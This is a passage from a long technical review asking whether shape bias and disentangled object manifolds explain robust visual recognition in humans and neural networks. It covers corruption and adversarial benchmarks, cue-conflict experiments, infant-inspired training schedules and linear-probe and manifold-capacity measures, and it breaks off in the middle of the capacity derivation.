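# Shape bias and disentangled object manifolds as explanations of robust visual recognition

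## Robust recognition and its two proposed explanations

Visual object recognition is the ability to name what an image shows, such as a cat, a chair or a particular face. People do it in a fraction of a second, and can still do it when the image is noisy, blurred, poorly lit or taken from an odd angle. Artificial neural networks learn to do it from large collections of labelled photographs. They now match or beat people on many recognition tests, yet a change too small for a person to notice can make them fail. Robustness is how much recognition accuracy a person or network keeps when an image changes but the object in it stays the same.

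Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have proposed two explanations for the robustness of human vision. The first is that people rely more on an object's shape than on its surface texture. The second is that the visual system transforms each image in stages until a flat boundary can separate the responses to one object from the responses to all others. Both properties often accompany robustness, but it is much less clear that either produces it.

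### Kinds of robustness

Common corruptions are degradations that occur naturally, such as noise, blur or low contrast. The usual test for them is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They took test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and degraded them in 15 ways at five levels of severity. A classifier's score is its average accuracy over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity.

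An adversarial perturbation is a small image change that someone computes to make a particular model misclassify. Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for the change $\tau$ that does the most damage within a size limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\tau = \underset{\|\tau\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\tau),\, y\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The norm $\|\tau\|_p$ measures the size of the change; with the most common norm, $\varepsilon$ caps how much any single pixel value may change. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, give the example of a llama photograph perturbed at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.015. The perturbed image looks the same as the original, but a standard network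 labelled it a Komodo lizard with 99.63% confidence. Adversarial tests therefore measure the worst case an attacker can find near each image, whereas corruption tests measure average-case performance.

Other tests use new pictures instead of altered ones. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) gives two well-known examples. ObjectNet changes viewpoints and backgrounds, and ImageNet-R changes the style of the image, for instance by replacing photographs with paintings or sculptures.

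Improving one kind of robustness does not necessarily improve another. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 image classifiers and found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to either corruptions or changes of style. They also compared 11 standard models with counterparts trained on adversarially perturbed images. With this adversarial training, the fraction of clean accuracy retained under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.52, while the fraction retained under common corruptions fell from 0.66 to 0.62, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another set of models, a long training recipe called A1 raised adversarial robustness from 0.12 to 0.47 but lowered corruption robustness from 0.50 to 0.06.

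Even within one family, transfer is inconsistent. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues trained networks on a few corruptions at a time and found that they mostly became robust to those corruptions alone. They also concluded that corruption robustness does not promote robustness to natural changes in images. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disagreed in part in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). In their tests, gains on artificial benchmarks could carry over to real changes in texture and local image statistics, but the same methods did not help when the photographs came from a different part of the world. No method they tried helped consistently.

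The comparison between people and machines also depends on how the image is changed. Images scraped from the web often contain blur and compression, so networks trained on them have had practice with those distortions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that are unlikely to appear in such training data, including mosaics of unrelated pictures and bent vertical strips, and tested 19 people and 58 vision models. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on most of the distortions, but people still did better on the most severe version of the strips. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on similar tests. People now outperform the best models most clearly on adversarial perturbations, so anyone who claims that some property makes vision robust has to specify the kind of robustness.

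### Points, manifolds and flat boundaries

A classifier network passes an image through a series of layers, each made of many units. A unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, such as setting negative values to zero. If a layer has $N$ units, each image produces $N$ numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in the layer's representation space, a space with one axis per unit. ResNet-50, the network used in many experiments on this subject, has 2,048 units in its last layer before the output.

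From that last layer the network computes one score for each class. If $r$ is the image's point, the score for "cat" is $w_{\text{cat}} \cdot r + b_{\text{cat}}$, a weighted sum plus a constant, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The border between "cat" and "elephant" is the set of points where the two scores are equal:

$$(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{elephant}}) \cdot r + (b_{\text{cat}} - b_{\text{elephant}}) = 0$$

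This equation describes a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane, which is also flat, in 2,048. Two sets of points are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. The output step can only separate points with hyperplanes, so the earlier layers have to arrange the points to be linearly separable.

Suppose someone photographs a cat from many angles and distances, in sunlight and by lamplight. Each photograph can be represented as a point in a space. Turning the cat slightly moves the point slightly, so all the possible views form a continuous surface, called the cat's object manifold. (The views of all cats together form a class manifold.) If the axes of the space are raw pixel values, this surface is strongly curved and winds around the surfaces of other objects. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*,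 DiCarlo and Cox (2007) compared two such manifolds to two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. The sheets never pass through each other, so the information about which object is present is preserved, but no flat cut can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox demonstrated this with computer models of two faces in images of 120 by 120 pixels, where mild variation in pose, position, size and lighting was enough to tangle the manifolds.

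Disentanglement, or untangling, transforms the manifolds so that a flat boundary can separate them. A linear transformation, which only computes weighted sums, cannot achieve this alone, because any flat boundary that separated two sets after the transformation would correspond to one that already separated them in the original space. Disentanglement therefore requires the nonlinear steps between layers.

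The brain's counterpart to the network's layers is the ventral visual stream, a chain of cortical areas that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, reviewed the evidence that this stream supports object recognition. Damage near its start causes blindness in part of the visual field. Damage to IT can leave sight intact but impair the ability to tell complex objects apart, although some lesion studies found no such deficit. Artificially stimulating IT neurons in monkeys shifts their reports of what they see. As in the network, each image is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A flat boundary in this space is biologically plausible because a single downstream neuron could implement it by summing weighted inputs and firing above a threshold. When DiCarlo and his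 collaborators applied linear classifiers to recordings from monkey IT, the classifiers could identify an object's category from activity within 300 milliseconds of the image appearing.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and networks on computer-generated images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People still saw a cat, but a standard network classified it as an elephant. The paper defines shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including contours inside its outline, and texture as image content whose local statistics are the same across a region. Fur and elephant skin are both textures under this definition, and so is a picture packed with bottles, although a single bottle is not. A cue-conflict image has the shape of one class and the texture of another. Shape bias is the share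 of answers to such images that name the shape class, counting only answers that name either the shape class or the texture class. In geometric terms, the elephant-skinned cat is a point on the elephant side of the boundary in the standard network's representation space.

Machine learning also uses the word "disentangled" in a different sense. Bengio, Courville and Vincent, in *Representation Learning* (2012), wanted representations that separate the causes of an image, such as its light sources, the shapes in it and the materials of their surfaces. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) gives the usual formal version, in which each dimension of the representation responds to only one factor. For a picture of a cat, one unit would track the cat's pose, another its fur and another the lighting. Manifolds can be separable without such a code. Rotating the axes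 of the representation space mixes the units and ruins a one-unit-per-factor code, but each flat boundary between manifolds stays flat. Untangling object manifolds also doesn't have to discard information about the other factors. Using recordings from macaques, *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) shows that properties such as an object's size are also easier to read out linearly from V4 than from pixels, and easier still from IT.

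### Two explanations and a third possibility

The shape explanation holds that many image changes damage texture before they damage shape. Noise scrambles the fine grain of a cat's fur but leaves its ears, back and tail where they were. A system that recognises cats by shape therefore keeps most of its evidence, while one that relies on fur loses it. Shao and colleagues extended the argument to adversarial perturbations, which they interpreted as subtle disturbances of texture. Geirhos and colleagues supplied the first experimental support when they trained a network to rely less on texture and found it more robust than a standard network to every distortion they tested except blur.

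In the manifold explanation, robustness depends on how far an image's point can move before it crosses a boundary. Every corruption or perturbation moves the point, but if each object's manifold is compact and far from the others, the point stays on the correct side. On this view, the ventral stream builds up robustness area by area as it shrinks the manifolds and moves them apart. *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a reworked version of the llama study, reports this progression in human brain responses. It also reports that networks trained to match the responses of later areas withstood adversarial attacks better than networks trained to match earlier ones.

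The explanations are compatible, and the networks in the earlier version of that study also gave more shape-based answers when the area guiding them was higher in the stream. DiCarlo and colleagues also suggested how one property might come from the other. They speculated that the brain learns to group images that appear close together in time, since these usually show the same object, and that sensitivity to shape is a by-product of this process.

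Both properties may also be by-products of something else, such as the variety of the training images or noise inside the system. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that began blurred, faint and short of colour and became clearer on a schedule based on measurements of human sight from birth to age 25. In the variant that most favoured shape, shape bias rose from 0.34 to 0.90. Networks trained on this schedule also coped better with corruptions and adversarial attacks. Since one change to the training images improved all three measurements, their rising together cannot show that shape bias caused the other two improvements.

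Noise raises a similar difficulty for the manifold explanation. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, compared an adversarially trained network with networks whose first stage imitated V1, including its random variability. Both kinds were more robust than a standard network, but for different reasons. In the adversarially trained network, the points for slightly perturbed copies of one image stayed close together from layer to layer. In the noisy networks, those points spread out. A weak attack moved the response no further than the noise already did, and this overlap made the networks robust. The manifolds for whole classes, however, widened less under attack in both kinds of network than in the standard one, as the manifold explanation predicts.

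### Telling a mechanism from a correlate

A property is a mechanism of robustness if changing it alone changes robustness, and only a correlate if it varies with robustness but has no such effect. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) show that a strong correlate need not be a mechanism. They measured which spatial frequencies, from coarse layout to fine detail, networks trained to match brain responses relied on. Across models, reliance on a middle band that people need for recognition had a rank correlation of 0.98 with adversarial robustness. But training new networks to favour that band directly did not improve robustness, and in some cases reduced it. Training networks to favour the lowest frequencies brought modest gains, even though it changed their frequency reliance far more than the brain data had.

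Experimenters cannot directly change a network's shape bias alone. They change the training images or the training objective, and either can alter much else, so it is easy to read too much into a positive result. A negative result is often more informative, because a property is not sufficient for robustness if it changes greatly while robustness stays the same, and it is not necessary if robustness remains after the property is removed.

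The explanations part on four questions:

1. What does the shape-bias score measure? It comes from one artificial kind of image and ignores every answer that names neither class, so a high score might not mean that a network uses the overall form of objects.
2. Does shape bias cause robustness? The training images that raise the score might also protect a network by some other route.
3. Does manifold geometry cause robustness? A network whose output step draws flat boundaries can classify perturbed images correctly only if those boundaries separate them, so separable manifolds may describe its success without explaining it.
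4. Does the brain fit? People choose shape over texture and IT supports linear readout, but neither fact establishes that human robustness comes from that property.

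## The case that relying on shape makes vision robust

### Children and the shapes of things

Young children who learn a new noun tend to extend it to other things of the same shape. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones reported this in 1988, after an experiment with invented words. In Scientific American's account, a researcher called a wooden object a "dax" and then asked which of seven other toys were daxes. Some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and some had the same size and texture but a different shape. A Macmillan textbook figure adapted from the study shows that children mostly chose the objects with the same shape, even when the surface or size differed.

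Psychologists call this habit the shape bias, and the machine-learning measure is named after it. The habit grows stronger between 18 and 24 months, according to Yee, Jones and Smith (2012), in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias in Early Noun Learning*, and it predicts how fast a child's vocabulary will grow. It differs somewhat from recognising objects by shape. The toys in the naming task are simple and the matching toy has exactly the same shape, so a child mainly needs to know that shape decides the name.

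Yee and her co-authors therefore added a test of recognition. They built grey "caricatures" of familiar things, such as a hammer or an ice cream, from two to four geometric blocks, and asked 55 children aged 18 to 24 months to pick out the one the researchers named. They also followed ten more children for six months. Children could recognise the caricatures before they began to apply new names to objects of the same shape. This order fits the shape explanation because it suggests that shape is part of how children see objects, not only a rule they learn about words.

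Toddlers can also recognise objects from their outlines alone. In Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*, they recognised silhouettes of eight familiar kinds of object about as well as realistic images. They did worse with blurred images, block models and isolated patches of detail.

### People and networks given conflicting cues

Geirhos and colleagues cited the 1988 experiment as evidence that shape is the most important cue in human object recognition. Many researchers assumed that networks also relied on shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects. But some networks could still classify pictures whose overall shape had been scrambled, which suggested that texture alone might be enough for these networks.

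To separate the cues, they collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three from each category. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They then combined an object with a texture by iterative style transfer. This method adjusts an image's pixels so that a trained network's responses to it match the responses to the object photograph at each position, which preserves the contours. It also makes the correlations between the network's units, averaged over the image, match those for the texture picture. These averages record which local patterns occur together but not where, so matching them reproduces the texture without the picture's layout.

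There were 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture. The analysis left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds. A noise pattern followed for 200 milliseconds to limit further processing in the brain and make the comparison with networks fairer. The observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture, and stated that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the images into the same 16 categories.

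When people named either the shape or the texture category, they chose shape 95.9% of the time. The corresponding figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet. The whole study comprised nine experiments with 97 observers and 48,560 trials, but the human figure comes from only ten observers, who each saw all 1,280 images in this version of the test.

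Two more groups of ten saw the same images with different instructions. Those asked to ignore the texture answered almost exactly like the first group. Those asked to ignore the shape still showed a substantial shape bias, so the preference cannot come only from how people interpreted an ambiguous question.

The score itself is a simple fraction:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

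Shape bias is $N_{\text{shape}}/(N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}})$, where $N_{\text{shape}}$ counts the answers that name the shape category and $N_{\text{texture}}$ counts those that name the texture category. The score ignores all other answers, so it doesn't measure how often a network recognises the shape. Suppose a network classifies 100 images of cats with elephant skin and answers "cat" 30 times, "elephant" 10 times and something else, such as "oven", 60 times. Its shape bias is 30/(30 + 10), or 0.75. A second network that answers "cat" 72 times, "elephant" 24 times and "oven" 4 times also scores 0.75, although it recognised the shape more than twice as often. A third network that answers "cat" 60 times and "elephant" 40 times scores only 0.60, although it recognised the shape twice as often as the first.

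Wrong answers matter in practice because both people and networks found a substantial share of the images hard to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also raises doubts about the images themselves, with examples in which the supposed texture carries shape information too.

Results from the study's other pictures supported the same conclusion, though less clearly. The networks were much worse than people at recognising black silhouettes and edge drawings, but this might be because they had learned from photographs and drawings were unfamiliar. In a control experiment with 32 people, the experimenters cut object outlines out of texture pictures instead of using style transfer. People again preferred shape, while the networks' preference for texture was weaker than before.

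### Taking texture out of the training images

A network trained on ImageNet might favour texture only because texture is enough to get the labels right. If so, the same network should learn shape once texture stops being useful. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the texture of a painting.

To make each image, they picked one of 79,434 paintings at random and passed the photograph and the painting through a network that records where various local patterns occur. Each kind of pattern has its own channel, which is a grid of numbers covering the image. The method, called AdaIN, then gives each channel of the photograph the mean and spread of the same channel in the painting:

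$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

Here $x$ is a channel of the photograph and $y$ is the matching channel of the painting. $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the grid. Subtracting $\mu(x)$ and dividing by $\sigma(x)$ removes the photograph's overall level and strength for that pattern, and the remaining terms replace them with the painting's. The places where the pattern is stronger or weaker stay the same, so most of the layout survives. A second network turns the altered channels back into an image.

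The result might be a lemur in thick brushstrokes, still labeled "lemur". Another lemur gets the style of a different painting, and a truck may get a similar style, so brushstrokes don't help predict the label. The cue-conflict test used the slower iterative method, so a network could not do well on it just by learning the quirks of AdaIN.

The experimenters still had to check that local patches were no longer enough to identify the object. They used BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50 that process images only in small squares. A BagNet adds up the evidence from all the squares but cannot use their arrangement, so it can recognise fur without detecting the outline of a cat. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the correct label is among the network's top five predictions.

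| Network | Largest square it can use | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No imposed limit | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0 | 10.0 |

A 9-by-9-pixel square covers only about 0.16% of the 224-by-224 images used here. Evidence from such squares is enough for 70% accuracy on ImageNet, but it is nearly useless on the stylised images. The unrestricted ResNet-50 loses much less accuracy, so it must be combining information across larger distances.

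Training on the stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network also reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs without further training, whereas a network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on stylised ones. The preference for texture therefore came from the training images, not from a limit of the architecture.

Geirhos and colleagues tested the shape-biased network on photographs degraded by several kinds of noise, reduced contrast, filters that removed coarse or fine detail, and eidolon distortions, which scramble an image by displacing its local structure. The network had seen none of these during training, yet it beat the standard network on almost all of them and approached human accuracy. It did worse than the standard network only on blurred images. The proposed explanation is that paintings contain a lot of fine detail, and that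 the network had come to depend on sharp edges, which blur removes.

The results on ImageNet-C are more mixed. Scores are mean corruption errors, which average a network's error rates relative to those of an older network, so lower is better. A standard ResNet-50 scored 76.7 and the network trained only on stylised images scored 77.3. The second network did better on Gaussian noise (71.2 against 79.8) and low contrast (63.6 against 71.4), but much worse on out-of-focus blur (88.8 against 74.7) and JPEG compression (89.3 against 76.8). Part of the problem was that it was less accurate even on undamaged ImageNet photographs, where its top prediction was correct for 60.2% of images, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

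Training on stylised and ordinary images together worked better, reducing the corruption error to 69.3 and improving results on 13 of the 15 corruptions. It lowered ordinary accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points. A final round of training on ordinary photographs raised that accuracy slightly above its original level, but the corruption error went back up to 73.8. The network with the 81% shape bias therefore did not have the best corruption score, and the stylised images may have helped partly by adding variety to the training data.

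### Robustness in childhood

If human robustness came mainly from practice with noisy and blurred images, it should be low in small children and grow over many years. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2023), with 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. The task resembled the earlier laboratory experiments, but participants played a detective, spy, scientist or safari guide and pointed at icons on a printed sheet. One group saw photographs with up to 35% of the pixels turned black or white, another saw eidolon distortions, and a third saw cue-conflict images.

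The youngest children, aged 4 to 6, made more mistakes than adults even on clean photographs. But as noise or eidolon distortion increased, their accuracy fell by about the same proportion as that of adults. Much of the gap between the two groups came from a few categories. The children recognised only 36% of clocks in clean photographs, against 97% for adults, but did nearly as well as adults on airplanes. Huber and colleagues concluded that the children had not yet learned some categories but were already robust on those they knew.

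Shape bias in the cue-conflict experiment changed equally little with age. It was 0.88 in the youngest group and between 0.88 and 0.97 in the others. Children also tended to fail on the same noisy images as adults, whereas networks failed on different ones. These comparisons are limited because each experiment included only three adults, and the noise and eidolon images came from a set that adults had recognised before.

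Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images a person has seen by a given age. They counted each fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one spot, as a new image. By this generous count, adolescents aged 13 to 15 had seen about 779 million images. SWAG, the network closest to them in robustness, had processed 7.2 billion during training, over nine times as many. Two networks trained on ImageNet had processed about as many images as the youngest children had seen, but were 15% to 30% less robust. The estimate is rough, and under one set of assumptions BiT-M, a network trained on 14 million images, was about as efficient as a child.

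Human robustness therefore doesn't seem to require billions of images, and early reliance on shape is one possible reason. Huber and colleagues suggest others, including continuous input from several senses, assumptions built in by evolution, and the replay of memories during sleep. Their results also complicate the shape explanation, because the networks trained on the most data matched or beat people on distorted images despite having a lower shape bias than people do. At least in machines, this kind of robustness doesn't require human-like reliance on shape.

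### Training networks on infant-like vision

Lu and colleagues based their developmental training on the idea that poor early eyesight may help people learn shape. Newborns see little fine detail, so they have mostly coarse structure to learn from. The training schedule changes acuity, contrast and colour separately over 300 months of simulated age.

For acuity, the program blurs each image. The width of the blur is

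$$\sigma = \frac{w}{750\,x}$$

Here $x$ is acuity on the eye-chart scale, and $w$ is the image width in pixels. For an image 100 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 gives a blur of 4 pixels, 20/100 gives about 0.67, and normal adult acuity of 20/20 gives 0.13, which is hardly visible.

For contrast, the program splits the image into spatial frequencies and deletes those whose power is below a threshold:

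$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(\lfloor t/\lambda \rfloor, 1)}$$

$P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest frequency, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at age $t$ in months, scaled from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are settings. With $\beta$ at 0.0001 and sensitivity at zero, as in a newborn, the program removes every frequency with less than a ten-thousandth of the maximum power. The threshold falls to zero as sensitivity reaches its adult level. For colour, the program mixes a grey copy of the image with the coloured one and gradually increases the share of colour.

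Lu and colleagues trained three main variants for 300 passes through the data. DVD-S aged by one month per pass, so its vision kept maturing until the end of training. DVD-B aged by two months per pass and DVD-P by four, so they trained for longer with adult vision. A longer period of immature vision favours shape but somewhat lowers ordinary accuracy, and the three variants balance the two differently.

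On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories, shape bias rose from 0.34 with standard training to 0.90. Contrast accounted for most of the change. Maturing contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for maturing acuity alone. This was unexpected, because earlier work had emphasised blur. Lu and colleagues explain that strong low frequencies carry the overall structure of an object, while weak ones add little more than uniform texture. A contrast threshold removes the weak low frequencies, which blur keeps along with the strong ones.

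The order of the images also affected shape bias. The experimenters trained another network on the same kinds of degraded image but shuffled the ages. From the equivalent of 20 months onwards, its shape bias stayed below that of the network trained in chronological order. Ordinary data augmentation, which mixes altered images at random, would not produce this difference.

The robustness tests covered 16 types of image corruption. At high severity, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the standard network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when image quality was poor, for example from heavy compression. As blur increased, its accuracy fell roughly as it did for 20 human observers. This removes the exception that Geirhos and colleagues had found, although a network trained on blurred images would be expected to cope with blur. That training is unlikely to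 be the whole reason, since the standard network was also trained on some blurred images.

Accuracy under adversarial attack also improved, from 11% to 39% against projected gradient descent, which refines its perturbation over many steps, and from 17% to 40% against a one-step attack. However, these attacks were very weak. Their largest $\varepsilon$ was 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, while a common test allows four steps. Adversarially trained networks did well against such attacks, but they did worse than DVD-B against random noise, and their shape bias remained far below the human range.

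Two results favour a link between shape and robustness. The contrast component increased shape bias the most, and it also increased robustness to corruptions and attacks the most. In most tests, robustness also rose as the period of immature vision grew longer, from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S. However, both comparisons used a single trained network per condition, and both results would also be expected if contrast training produced shape bias and robustness separately.

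Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a test of shape recognition that does not rely on style transfer. Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. In each image, the parts of a scene together form a hidden shape. Hemmat and colleagues made the images by giving an image generator a black-and-white mask of the shape and a description of a scene, such as a medieval village. The roofs and streets might then trace the outline of a cat. Hemmat and colleagues report that people almost always identified the hidden shape, while leading models of the time scored below 40% when given no examples.

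The version that Lu and colleagues used hides 16 shapes in 11 kinds of scene. Networks with developmental training recognised the shapes better than any others they tested, and grouped the images by shape while other networks grouped them by scene. Networks trained on stylised images did poorly, despite their high shape-bias scores. So the two kinds of training seem to teach networks different things, even though both raise the score.

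The comparison included the commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which much stronger models have since replaced, so it is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. In newer experiments, research networks still show a preference for texture under standard training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports this preference in standard image encoders and a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that models trained to generate images favour shape more than conventional classifiers do, though the balance varies widely between kinds of object.

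### A second test of infant-like training

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, tried a similar approach without labels. They trained networks on videos of objects to give similar responses to different versions of the same view. The images went from grey to coloured and from blurred to sharp in five stages, modelled on the first year of life. In place of a contrast threshold, the training also encouraged similar responses to neighbouring video frames, which usually show the same object from a slightly different angle.

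Order mattered here too, and this time the experimenters measured its effect on robustness directly. With the colour schedule alone, corruption error was 84.8 in the natural order, 87.3 when shuffled and 94.1 when reversed, compared with 90.8 for full colour throughout. Combining colour, blur and continuity reduced the error to 72.0, well below any of the three alone.

Cai and colleagues then used the infant-like stage for the first 30% of training and standard image alterations for the rest, and they kept the continuity between frames throughout. The videos came from a camera worn on a young child's head. They tried two learning methods, SimCLR and DINO, each with a ResNet and with a vision transformer, which compares patches from across the image. The table compares the results with standard training. Corruption error is measured on ImageNet images, and lower is better.

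| Method and network | Shape bias, standard (%) | Shape bias, infant-like (%) | Corruption error, standard | Corruption error, infant-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet | 41.1 | 45.1 | 71.3 | 64.8 |
| SimCLR, transformer | 19.8 | 29.1 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| DINO, ResNet | 19.3 | 24.0 | 77.4 | 66.7 |
| DINO, transformer | 19.1 | 19.2 | 70.2 | 70.3 |

Three of the four networks improved in both shape bias and robustness, and the fourth improved in neither, as the shape explanation would predict. But among those three, the network with the largest gain in shape bias had the smallest gain in robustness. The shape-bias scores are also less certain than they look, because they cover only three object categories and their denominator includes every image that any of the compared networks classified by shape or texture. They are therefore not comparable with the scores of Geirhos or Lu. On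 plain silhouettes, where only shape can help, the SimCLR ResNet fell from 54.4% to 41.1% after infant-like training, while the DINO transformer rose from 51.1% to 62.2%.

The gains in shape bias were much smaller than those of Lu and colleagues. The missing contrast threshold might explain this, since acuity alone had little effect in Lu and colleagues' study, but the two studies also used different training data, learning methods and scores.

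### Why shape might survive damage

The causal argument behind all these experiments is that most distortions damage texture before they damage shape. Geirhos and colleagues mention noise, rain and snow, and propose that people are robust because they rely on shape.

A small calculation shows why this is plausible for noise. Suppose a cat is 30 brightness levels darker than the wall behind it, and its fur varies around its average with a standard deviation of 10 levels. Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 20 to every pixel. To find the cat's outline, a system can compare the average of 100 pixels on one side of the edge with the average of 100 on the other. The noise mostly cancels, leaving an error of

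$$20 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{100}} \approx 2.8$$

levels (ignoring the variation of the fur itself), so a difference of 30 is still obvious. A system that identifies fur by how much its brightness varies has a harder time. The variance of the fur was $10^2 = 100$, and the noise adds $20^2 = 400$, for a total of 500. Averaging over more pixels doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

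The same reasoning can extend to adversarial perturbations. An attacker can brighten all the pixels on the darker side of the edge and darken all those on the brighter side, so the changes no longer cancel. But with a limit of four levels per pixel, the difference of 30 shrinks only to 22. Four levels are enough to add a faint texture or distort an existing one.

Both calculations assume that the system uses strong contours and averages over a large enough area. Shape also includes thin lines and sharp corners, which blur can destroy and a small perturbation can imitate. The network trained on paintings had a high shape bias but still did badly on blur, probably because it relied on such edges. The argument therefore supports relying on large, high-contrast structure more than relying on shape in general, and the shape-bias score does not distinguish between the two.

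## How the disentanglement of object manifolds is measured

### Linear probes

The simplest test of disentanglement is to train a linear classifier on the responses of one layer or brain area to labelled images, then measure how accurately it labels new ones. Machine-learning researchers call this classifier a linear probe, and they freeze the network while training the probe so that the layer's responses don't change. Like the network's own output step, the probe can only draw flat boundaries, so high accuracy on new images means that such boundaries separate the classes well in that layer. Repeating the test on every layer shows how far into the network the classes become separable.

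The test images have to be new because a flat boundary can fit any labels if the space has enough dimensions. In a layer with 2,048 units, a probe can almost always separate 1,000 training images perfectly, even if they are randomly assigned to two classes.

Accuracy on new images is more informative, but it stops distinguishing between networks once they all score highly. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. All the networks scored above 99% on their training images and between 88% and 95% on new ones. The researchers then froze the networks and trained probes to sort photographs from classes the networks had never seen. The accuracy of these probes could differ drastically between networks with nearly the same score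 on the original classes.

Accuracy also doesn't show why the classes are separable. It might rise from one layer to the next because each class has become more compact, or because the classes have moved further apart. The manifold explanation makes claims about both, so testing it requires measuring each separately. Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, describe the same gap in neuroscience. Methods for visualising brain activity show its spatial organisation, and classifiers show how much information it carries, but neither connects the two. Manifold capacity was designed to connect them.

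### How many points a flat boundary can separate

The theory of capacity began with single points. Suppose there are $P$ random points in a space with $N$ axes, and a coin toss labels each of them +1 or −1. Thomas Cover's counting theorem gives the number of labellings, out of $2^P$, for which some flat boundary through the origin puts all the +1 points on one side and all the −1 points on the other:

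$$C(P, N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

The theorem requires only that no group of $N$ or fewer points is linearly dependent, which is practically certain for random points. With two axes and three points, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labellings. With two axes and four points, it gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of 16, or half.

The fraction is one half when there are twice as many points as axes. Dividing the formula by $2^P$ gives the probability of getting at most $N-1$ heads in $P-1$ tosses of a fair coin. When $P = 2N$, there are $2N-1$ tosses, and this probability is one half by symmetry. In a large space, the change from separable to inseparable is abrupt. With 2,000 units, the fraction of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is about 99.9% for 3,800 points, 50% for 4,000 and 0.1% for 4,200. The capacity for points is the ratio $P/N$ at this transition, which is 2.

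In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner extended the result to boundaries with a margin, a gap that every point must keep from the boundary. If the margin is $\kappa$, the capacity $\alpha_0$ is given by

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_0(\kappa)} = \int_{-\infty}^{\kappa} (\kappa - t)^2\, \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, dt$$

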